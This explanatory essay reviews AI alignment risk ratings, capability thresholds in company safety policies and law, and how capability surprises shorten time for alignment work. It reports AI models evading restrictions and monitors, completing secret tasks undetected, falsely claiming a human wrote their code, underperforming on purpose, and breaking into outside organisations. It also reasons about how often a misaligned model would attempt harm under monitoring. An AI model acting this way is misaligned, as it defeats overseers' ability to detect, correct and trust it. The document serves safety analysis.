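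Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, and the most severe all involved early versions of the model. Its monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. If that is right, the misalignment was serious but not egregious, because the model was not working against its developers in general.

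The incidents also show a weakness in the tests behind the favourable judgement. Anthropic for the first time held a model back from wide use by staff for 24 hours of alignment testing, and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this was partly because such behaviour is rare and tends to occur in very long sessions, which its automated investigator struggles to imitate. It changed the training in response and considers the final model greatly improved, but does not claim to have removed the tendency completely.

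### What the risk rating measures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating concerns the risk that the model could use its access inside a powerful organisation to make a later disaster more likely, for example by falsifying safety research, planting security holes that later models could exploit, corrupting the data used to train its successors, or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic is most concerned about actions that would raise the likelihood of major harm by a very large amount, such as half or more. The rating is therefore mostly about how Mythos Preview could contribute to a catastrophe involving a more powerful system, and less about whether it could cause one alone.

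Anthropic first asks whether the model would attempt such actions, then whether an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that the model would not try, less than it had for earlier models, partly because the model was known to act recklessly and partly because it had become somewhat better at acting in secret. Its greater ability to hide its actions makes the absence of observed misbehavior less reassuring.

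SHADE-Arena, one of the tests of this skill, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret second one, and checks whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote out their reasoning at length, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. This rate is still low, but a model's skill can make it harder to see whether the model is aligned. The guide comparison leaves out this source of risk, because skill at climbing does not hide a guide's carelessness.

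Anthropic's safeguards also had known gaps. Anthropic deliberately trained a different model to put faults into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Its alignment audit did not detect this model, although its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring, and the best strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such a strategy without being told about it.

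Anthropic also expects that a misaligned model would usually make more than one attempt, which would give the monitoring several chances to catch it. If a model has n good opportunities and independently acts on each with probability p, then:

P(exactly one attempt) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attempt in n opportunities is highest when the model makes an attempt at each with probability p = 1/n. That chance is about 39% with ten opportunities and about 37% with a very large number. Even a model that chose this rate would therefore probably not make exactly one attempt if it had ten or more opportunities. The argument is weaker if the monitoring would miss every attempt for the same reason, or if the first attempt does the damage. Anthropic accepts that some attacks could change the model or its instructions so that no second attempt is needed.

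### Whether the figures support the claim

Deceptive behaviour fell by more than half. If attempts at something catastrophic had halved, the model would still be riskier than Opus 4.6 if its chance of succeeding, given its skill and opportunities, had more than doubled. If attempts had become 100 times rarer, that chance would have to be more than 100 times greater for the model to be riskier. In the earlier example of two imaginary models, Model B would have to be 1/32 as likely as Model A to be misaligned for the two to be equally risky.

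Anthropic's figures are not enough to determine which of these situations applies. The company reports how often the model misbehaved in minor ways, but gives no probability that it would attempt something catastrophic. It describes the model's wider use and greater capabilities without saying how much either had grown since Opus 4.6. It gives both the overall rating and the ratings of individual safeguards, mostly "weak" or "moderate", in words. Without more numbers, outside readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check the result.

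The record of minor incidents gives the claim some support. In the audit, Mythos Preview was less reckless with its tools than earlier models, but Anthropic saw more incidents in actual use. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the wider range of work that people gave the model, as the guide comparison predicts. But it attributes a smaller part to "incrementally worse behavior" in early versions, and it does not give the number of comparable incidents with Opus 4.6. The evidence also concerns failures that a company can survive and learn from, and it is unknown whether catastrophic attempts follow the same pattern.

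Anthropic's ranking of the two models is still plausible. The gain in hacking skill was large, the company relied on the model more, and halving minor deception is a modest improvement compared with the changes in ability that could matter for a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that a much more capable model with similar propensities would probably be riskier still, so the company's safety measures have to improve faster as capability grows. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) originally claimed, on 7 April, that there was an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, the company more cautiously limited this claim to the kinds of failure it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

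### Later Claude models

The next increase in capability did not bring better alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the underlying model as the company's most capable yet. In behavioural tests, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable in alignment to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In one case, to avoid a second review, it tried to claim that a human had written its code.

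Fable 5 also went on general sale, and this wider access opened new routes to harm that a benchmark score would not have shown. Anthropic added two to its list: the model might undermine research at other large AI developers, or decisions inside major governments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its rating also rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July to "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports one such disclosure, that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and its models had broken into the systems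 of real organisations.

The estimate therefore rose because of new evidence about behaviour. The models in those incidents had not become more capable since Anthropic first assessed them, so someone who followed only their benchmark scores would have had no reason to revise the estimate.

Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results on alignment. Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe unproven claims of permission, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a job. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

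The table gives Anthropic's own judgements of four models.

| Model | Measured alignment | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Best so far | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Low |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Behind Mythos 5.1 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 | Low |

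Sonnet 5's lower rating comes from its *System Card* (2026). The model is weaker than Anthropic's best, so the rating fits the view that less capable models are less dangerous, but the labels are too loose to show a trend. In April, Anthropic called the risk very low. In June it wrote that the risk "remains" low, and in September it described the move from very low to low as new. It is unclear whether the June wording reflected a real change or a looser use of the same scale.

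### Astra and the limits of a completion rate

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved. In OpenAI's own tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its capability probably mattered too, since a model that exceeds its instructions does more harm if it is skilled. But high capability alone did not stop OpenAI from later releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on hard professional and scientific tasks.

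The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, has also compared two of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute put a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

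Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but this does not show that it was four times as willing to attack. A model completes an attack only if it tries and also has the skill to succeed:

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate when it tries

Very different combinations of willingness and skill could produce the institute's two figures. The attempt and success rates in this table are invented, but every row gives 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra.

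| Possible explanation | Sol tries | Sol succeeds when it tries | Astra tries | Astra succeeds when it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is more skilled and equally willing | 36.5% | 17.3% | 36.5% | 80% |
| Astra is more willing and equally skilled | 12.6% | 50% | 58.4% | 50% |
| Astra is more skilled but less willing | 63% | 10% | 36.5% | 80% |

In the bottom row, Astra is better behaved than Sol in that it attempts attacks less often, but it completes far more of them. Anthropic believes it saw the same pattern in Mythos Preview.

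A model cannot succeed more often than it tries, so Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of runs, which is worrying whatever Sol did. If Sol tried at least as often as Astra, it must have failed in at least 78% of its attempts.

Testers can separate willingness from skill by counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic did this when it reviewed the training of Mythos Preview. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. An equally willing model that never failed would have succeeded five times as often, and counting only successes would have made it look five times worse behaved. But failed attempts can be hard to recognise, because a weak model's clumsy first steps may look like ordinary exploration. Testers can also measure skill separately by instructing each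 model to carry out the attack in a simulation.

The completion rate still matters for estimating how much damage a model might do in a similar setting, since failed attacks usually do less harm. But judging whether OpenAI's newer model is worse aligned than its older one requires the attempt rate.

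## Capability thresholds in safety policies and law

A company deciding whether to release a model cannot wait until researchers have distinguished the model's willingness to attack from its ability to do so. Most written safety rules therefore set capability thresholds, which are predetermined levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and finds such thresholds in most of them.

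### How a threshold works

In its first policy, written in 2023, Anthropic made what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model had enough biological knowledge to help someone create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability threshold, or if they were above it and the stronger safeguards were already in place.

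Setting a capability threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending heavily on a model, that an ability it once found alarming is acceptable. But the company must also be able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic found this much harder than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because the tests are too easy. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. When it has been unsure whether a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic has added the safeguards anyway.

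The "then" half of the rule also needs a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each threshold for danger with a threshold for the safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can break into ordinary company networks, the company's monitoring must catch 99% of simulated attempts. If the monitoring cannot reach that level, the company should pause.

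Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy, in a version since replaced, scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores involve subjective judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Still, no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards, so a company could cross such a threshold without having specific safeguards to add.

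### Measuring ability and worrying about risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the case for starting from risk thresholds, which define how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

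A risk threshold limits what society cares about, and it lets a company compare very different dangers. Suppose a company's capability threshold for hacking allows a 1% chance of disaster and its capability threshold for autonomy allows a 0.01% chance. The company would probably do better to move some safety effort from autonomy to hacking, but it can't tell this from the two capability levels alone.

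Nobody can estimate the risks from AI reliably, and a company that has to keep risk under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, work out how particular capabilities could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds where the risk would otherwise become too great. Companies would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on capability tests, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

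The three probabilities used earlier, for misalignment, ability and opportunity, show how this could work for misalignment. If a company will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, the highest chance it can allow that a misaligned model is able to cause a catastrophe is:

highest tolerable P(able) = tolerable risk / (P(misaligned) × P(opportunity))

Here the probability of opportunity is for models that are both misaligned and able. The figures below are illustrative.

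| Chance that the model is misaligned | Chance that it has the opportunity | Highest tolerable chance that it is able |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 50 |

If better monitoring reduces opportunity from 50% to 5%, the company can accept a model ten times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. Evidence about behaviour changes the acceptable likelihood in the same way. If alarming incidents made the company raise its estimate of misalignment from 10% to 20%, the 1 in 500 in the middle row would become 1 in 1,000. A capability threshold therefore contains an assumption about propensity, even if it is unstated. A company that applies one fixed threshold to all its models is either treating them as equally likely to be misaligned or assuming the worst about each one.

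Koessler and colleagues complained that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict. Anthropic came to a similar view of one of its own thresholds in October 2024, when it stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, required them. The change may well have been right, but outsiders have trouble telling, because a company would publish much the same kind of revision whether it was correcting a mistaken threshold or relaxing an inconvenient one.

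### Misuse and misalignment in company policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Both thresholds concern misuse by people, which the main safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and protection against theft, are meant to prevent.

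The threshold for misaligned systems depends on use as well as ability. A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately good at acting autonomously and at subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic thinks this applies mainly to systems used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. A model that is below the threshold when answering customers' tax questions might therefore cross it when running Anthropic's experiments.

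A system with good goals can cross this threshold, because the test is whether it could do the damage if something directed it to. Propensity matters later, when the developer must argue that the system will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only just plausible, Anthropic allows a simple argument that relies heavily on what the system cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, Anthropic expects some combination of restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether the system could sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

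Anthropic's remaining threshold, for automated research, covers both misuse and misalignment. A company's models would cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. The second condition is very demanding because it requires two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be 81-fold. Above this threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessment, so Anthropic wants the assessment to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

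An earlier version of the research threshold had already proved hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify its models' main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which was sensible given how hard it was to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

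None of this binds Anthropic very tightly. It expects to meet its own standard for misaligned systems but does not guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a pledge in earlier versions of the policy to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic has since dropped that pledge.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can independently find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. These abilities matter for both misuse and misalignment. The critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its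 Preparedness Framework* interprets the framework to mean that cybersecurity is the only one of the three areas in which a high level triggers safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI says that a combination of abilities triggers its misalignment safeguards. In February 2026, critics claimed that it had failed to apply them to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after reportedly operating on their own for days.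 That looks very much like long-range autonomy, and it would be better to discover that ability before a break-in.

In practice, OpenAI's decisions have also depended on how its models behave. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgently strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in, and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level. Astra had no part in the break-in, so OpenAI was responding to some models' behaviour as well as to a different model's possible capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, also because of the model's behaviour.

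OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's most capable training runs must now use a form of monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing required. The company admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. No capability test could have made up for that lack of monitoring. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among its risk tiers, alongside cyber-offence, weapons and harmful manipulation.

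The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Koessler and colleagues discuss, also relies on capability thresholds. They describe the three companies' policies as focusing mainly on weapons, cyber-attacks, persuasion and autonomy. For misalignment, Google DeepMind has committed to assessing abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), quotes this phrase. An ability to undermine control is much more closely related to catastrophe than a programming score is, but assessing it does not measure a system's propensity to use it.

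### The compute threshold in European law

The EU's AI Act starts by presuming that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, to train it. This is a less direct measure of risk than capability, which is itself only a proxy. The amount of computing stands in for capability because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

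Koessler and colleagues defend this use of computing power as a first filter because a company can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A provider can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A US executive order set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ operations, mainly to make companies report to the government. The government rescinded it in January 2025.

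The filter can treat nearly identical models differently, even when there is little reason to expect one to be much more dangerous than the other. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

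A fixed amount of computing also produces more capability as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed nine times as many two years earlier. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability. They might prefer not to, since some abilities become less dangerous as society's defences improve, but then the threshold would gradually come to represent a higher level of capability.

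The Act's later steps address the danger more directly. Providers can show that they comply by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Stix and colleagues explain that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which providers must assess and mitigate. Capability tests might be enough to satisfy such a duty if a model is clearly too weak to cause loss of control. A serious assessment of a highly capable model would also have to consider its propensities, because its capabilities alone are consistent with anything from negligible to severe risk.

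In the United States, California's SB 53 relies on companies' own policies. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have very little to enforce if a company had promised to act when a risk becomes "severe" without defining the word.

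### Arguing from inability

Stelling and colleagues use "inability argument" to mean the claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. They distinguish it from control arguments, which hold that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, and from alignment arguments, which hold that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An inability argument corresponds to the top row of the table above, where the developer assumes that the model is misaligned and that no safeguards restrain it.

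The argument depends on the model being as weak as it looks. Testers can miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but leaving out such techniques can have a large effect. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system in 20% of attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. If its attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, so a test that allowed only one would greatly understate how dangerous it is.

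The model might also do badly on purpose. This is a particular problem for an inability argument, whose appeal is that it assumes nothing about the model's goals. If a model could be hiding its ability, the developer has to show that it was trying, which requires evidence about its motives. A model can hide its ability more easily if it recognises that it is being tested, so evaluation awareness also weakens the argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats deception during evaluations as a risk that cuts across all the others, since a false result could hide any dangerous ability.

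To underperform deliberately, however, a model has to realise that a low score would help it and then fail convincingly. A very weak model probably cannot do this, so an inability argument still works for the models furthest from being dangerous. It becomes unreliable close to the threshold, where a developer would most like to use it.

A correct test result can also go out of date. Developers and customers keep improving a model's tools and software after its release, and a different harness can raise a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more hardware), or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. Such a schedule works if abilities grow steadily, but it would not help much if somebody published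 a much better tool a week after the assessment.

Finally, testers usually examine one copy of a model, whereas a company may run thousands. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its restrictions, and 1,000 copies try independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason, which would lower that figure. But they might divide up the work, share what they learn, and as a group do something no single copy could. Raman and colleagues recommend testing how models interact, as well as how separate abilities combine in one model.

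Like Stelling and colleagues, they advise leaving a margin of safety between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective computing power. The company later replaced this with a general requirement to estimate future improvements, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. A developer can be confident that a small chatbot is far below a threshold, but whether a leading model is far enough below is now mostly a matter of judgement.

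### Limiting what systems are allowed to do

Stix and colleagues think too little is known about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control to base preparations on that knowledge. They do not try to say how likely any particular capability is to lead to loss of control, how capabilities combine, or where thresholds should be set.

A capability threshold for loss of control would need to specify which abilities matter and what level of each is critical. Researchers have proposed different lists of relevant abilities. Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, while Uuk and colleagues reviewed eight properties that include behaviours as well as skills. Nobody has shown what level of any of these capabilities or properties is critical.

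Testing capabilities separately can miss risks that come from combining them. One model might be excellent at hacking but lose track of its work after an hour, while another can work for a week but cannot hack. Neither could carry out a long attack. A model with the first one's hacking skill and the second one's persistence might, although it would score no higher than the first on hacking or the second on persistence. OpenAI's rule about cyber risk and long-range autonomy addresses this kind of combination, but it covers only that pair.

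Stix and colleagues therefore want policymakers to concentrate on what people can control directly: the deployment context (the system's job and setting), the affordances the system has there, and its permissions, meaning what it may do with those affordances. Suppose a power company wants an AI system to schedule maintenance. The company should first recognise that a power station is a high-stakes setting and consider how a failure could spread to connected systems. Then it should decide what the scheduler needs. The scheduler has to read the maintenance records and suggest dates, but it doesn't need to switch off pumps. If it must be connected to the control system, the company can let it read the data but not change anything.

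These limits would help regardless of the system's goals or how capable it was. They would also help with what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions, which are failures that do not come from misalignment and that they expect might still happen even if someone solved the alignment problem. A power company can apply these limits without testing the system for deception.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits to loosen as economic and strategic pressure leads people to use AI in more critical settings and give it wider permissions. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it handles this pressure well. In that state, advanced systems either have enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something goes wrong, or could acquire what they lack on their own.

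One good reason to keep capability thresholds is that a system could acquire access on its own. Read-only permission seriously restricts a system that cannot break the access controls, but is much less of a restriction if the system can break them or persuade an engineer to hand over a password. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate people into giving them more permissions. Limiting permissions therefore also relies on an inability argument, namely that the system cannot get around the limits. A company needs capability tests to know how long its restrictions will hold and when to strengthen them.

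Thresholds are also useful because a company can test a model's abilities, and act on the results, before it has evidence of bad aims. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. If crossing a threshold leads to closer monitoring and investigation of the model's behaviour, a false alarm wastes time and money but does little other harm. Anthropic's current policy uses capability in this way. It requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the analysis must consider how the model's propensities, as well as its abilities, affect the risk.

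A capability threshold should not be a policy's only trigger for scrutiny. Wider access should also prompt a new assessment, which is why Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems includes how people use them. Bad behaviour should prompt an investigation. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would have warranted one regardless of their scores on capability tests.

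## How capability surprises change the time left for alignment work

Safety policies specify what a company must do once its models reach a certain level of capability. The company needs time to prepare for this, and it has less if models improve faster than it expected. News about capability could therefore change the risk of a catastrophe even if it is not evidence about any system's goals.

### Etzioni's canaries

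In early 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article about how to tell whether superintelligence was close. He wanted people to watch for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary in his sense is a new ability that shows bigger breakthroughs are on the horizon. He suggested four:

- AI systems that frame their own learning problems, like a person who decides to learn to drive, notices that parking is going badly and works on that.
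- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people do.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans.
- AI systems that pass limited versions of the Turing test by holding a real conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer.

Etzioni thought the canaries showed how far away human-level AI was. Once one fell, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he considered worry about superintelligence a distraction from existing problems such as unfair credit scoring.

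Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, answered Etzioni point by point in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He largely accepted the canaries as warning signs, and agreed that human-level AI would not be far off once an AI could do a doctor's whole job. For that reason, he rejected the claim that there would be ample time to prepare. Preparing for human-level AI might take many years, and he thought it naive to expect off-switches and red lines to be enough. He compared Etzioni to someone who would fund disease control only after a local epidemic had begun to spread.

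Kokotajlo also accused Etzioni of contradicting himself. This is a little unfair, because Etzioni never said how soon human-level AI would follow one of his canaries, or warning signs. But he gave no reason to think the wait would be long. At least one of these signs has appeared, since chatbots can now hold long conversations on difficult subjects. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to align much more capable systems.

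They disagreed about how long dangerous systems would take to follow a canary, and how long people would need to prepare. If AI doctors arrive five years before dangerous systems, people who wait for the doctors before preparing will be ready in time if preparation takes three years, but five years late if it takes ten. Neither claimed that a canary would show what an AI system wanted.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post added that some alignment work is useful only if it comes early. Researchers might discover that one way of building AI is much easier to make safe than others, but the discovery would help little once companies had committed to a different one.

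*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first published in 2021) proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs, or canaries. Experts list the milestones leading to some important event and map them, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone is a good canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch a few canaries that turn out not to matter than miss one that does.

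They tried the method on human-level AI. They interviewed 25 experts about what machine learning could not yet do, but drew the map themselves. They identified three tentative canaries: flexible memory, reasoning about things nobody can see (such as another person's intentions), and a way of representing the world as separate parts that a system can recombine. These are more basic than Etzioni's canaries. One of his, a working AI doctor, would need many skills and so might arrive only shortly before human-level AI, while flexible memory should come sooner.

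However, a map like this shows the order of the milestones but not the time between them. Suppose three milestones remain after a canary milestone is reached, and each takes two years. The last is six years away if researchers have to reach them one after another, but two years away if three teams can work on them at once. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some delay after a canary, that this delay may be very short, and that future maps should include timescales. They also warn that a good map of the route to powerful AI might help people build it sooner.

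### How a surprise can raise the risk

A capability surprise occurs when a system reaches some level of ability clearly earlier than informed forecasters expected. The argument that such a surprise raises the risk has four steps:

1. A system reaches a milestone surprisingly early.
2. So dangerous systems will probably arrive earlier than people thought.
3. So researchers will have done less alignment work by then.
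4. So those systems are more likely to be misaligned, and a catastrophe is more likely.

This argument concerns the chance that later, more powerful systems will be misaligned. It does not depend on the goals of the system that reached the milestone, which might be a harmless program for proving theorems. Even someone who believes that intelligence and goals are completely independent could therefore accept it.

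A capability result should change estimates of the time left for alignment work only if it is a surprise. A record score that everyone expected should not change those estimates, and a score lower than expected should lengthen them.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose researchers have a constant yearly rate λ of solving alignment, and dangerous systems arrive after T years. Then:

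P(unsolved at arrival) = e^(−λT)

If the rate of solving alignment is 10% a year, the chance that it is still unsolved is 61% after five years and 37% after ten. If an unsolved problem leads to catastrophe one time in five, having five years instead of ten raises the risk of catastrophe from about 7% to 12%.

The effect depends heavily on how hard alignment is, as the table shows.

| Yearly rate of solving alignment | Unsolved after ten years | Unsolved after five years | Increase |
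|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10% | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 50% | 0.7% | 8% | 8 points |

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless has little reason to be more worried by a surprise, since five extra years would probably not have been enough. The same is true of someone who thinks alignment is easy and expects to finish in time either way. In this model, halving the time left adds at most 25 percentage points to the risk, which happens when the rate is about 14% a year. The 10% example is therefore close to the case where a surprise matters most.

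Capable AI may also help with alignment research. If it triples the rate of progress in the last two years before dangerous systems arrive, the chance that alignment is unsolved falls to 25% with ten years and 41% with five. Losing five years still makes an unsolved problem about 1.65 times as likely, the same ratio as without AI help.

The model assumes that an early year of work is as useful as any other year without AI help. If alignment researchers can make progress only by studying systems that are almost dangerous, the early years contribute nothing. If the rate of solving the problem is zero until the last two years and 30% a year during them, the chance that it remains unsolved is 55% whether dangerous systems are five or ten years away. A surprise that brought those systems sooner would then raise this chance only if it shortened the last two years.

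Alternatively, some of the work may have to happen in sequence, however many people do it. If solving alignment takes at least seven years of experiments that each build on the last, a surprise that cut the time left from ten years to five would leave too little time to finish, which is far worse than the model implies.

### Whether surprises really bring forecasts forward

AI has recently improved very quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By then Epoch AI had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not for quite the same test. But the corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which is too few to explain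 a rise of more than 90 points.

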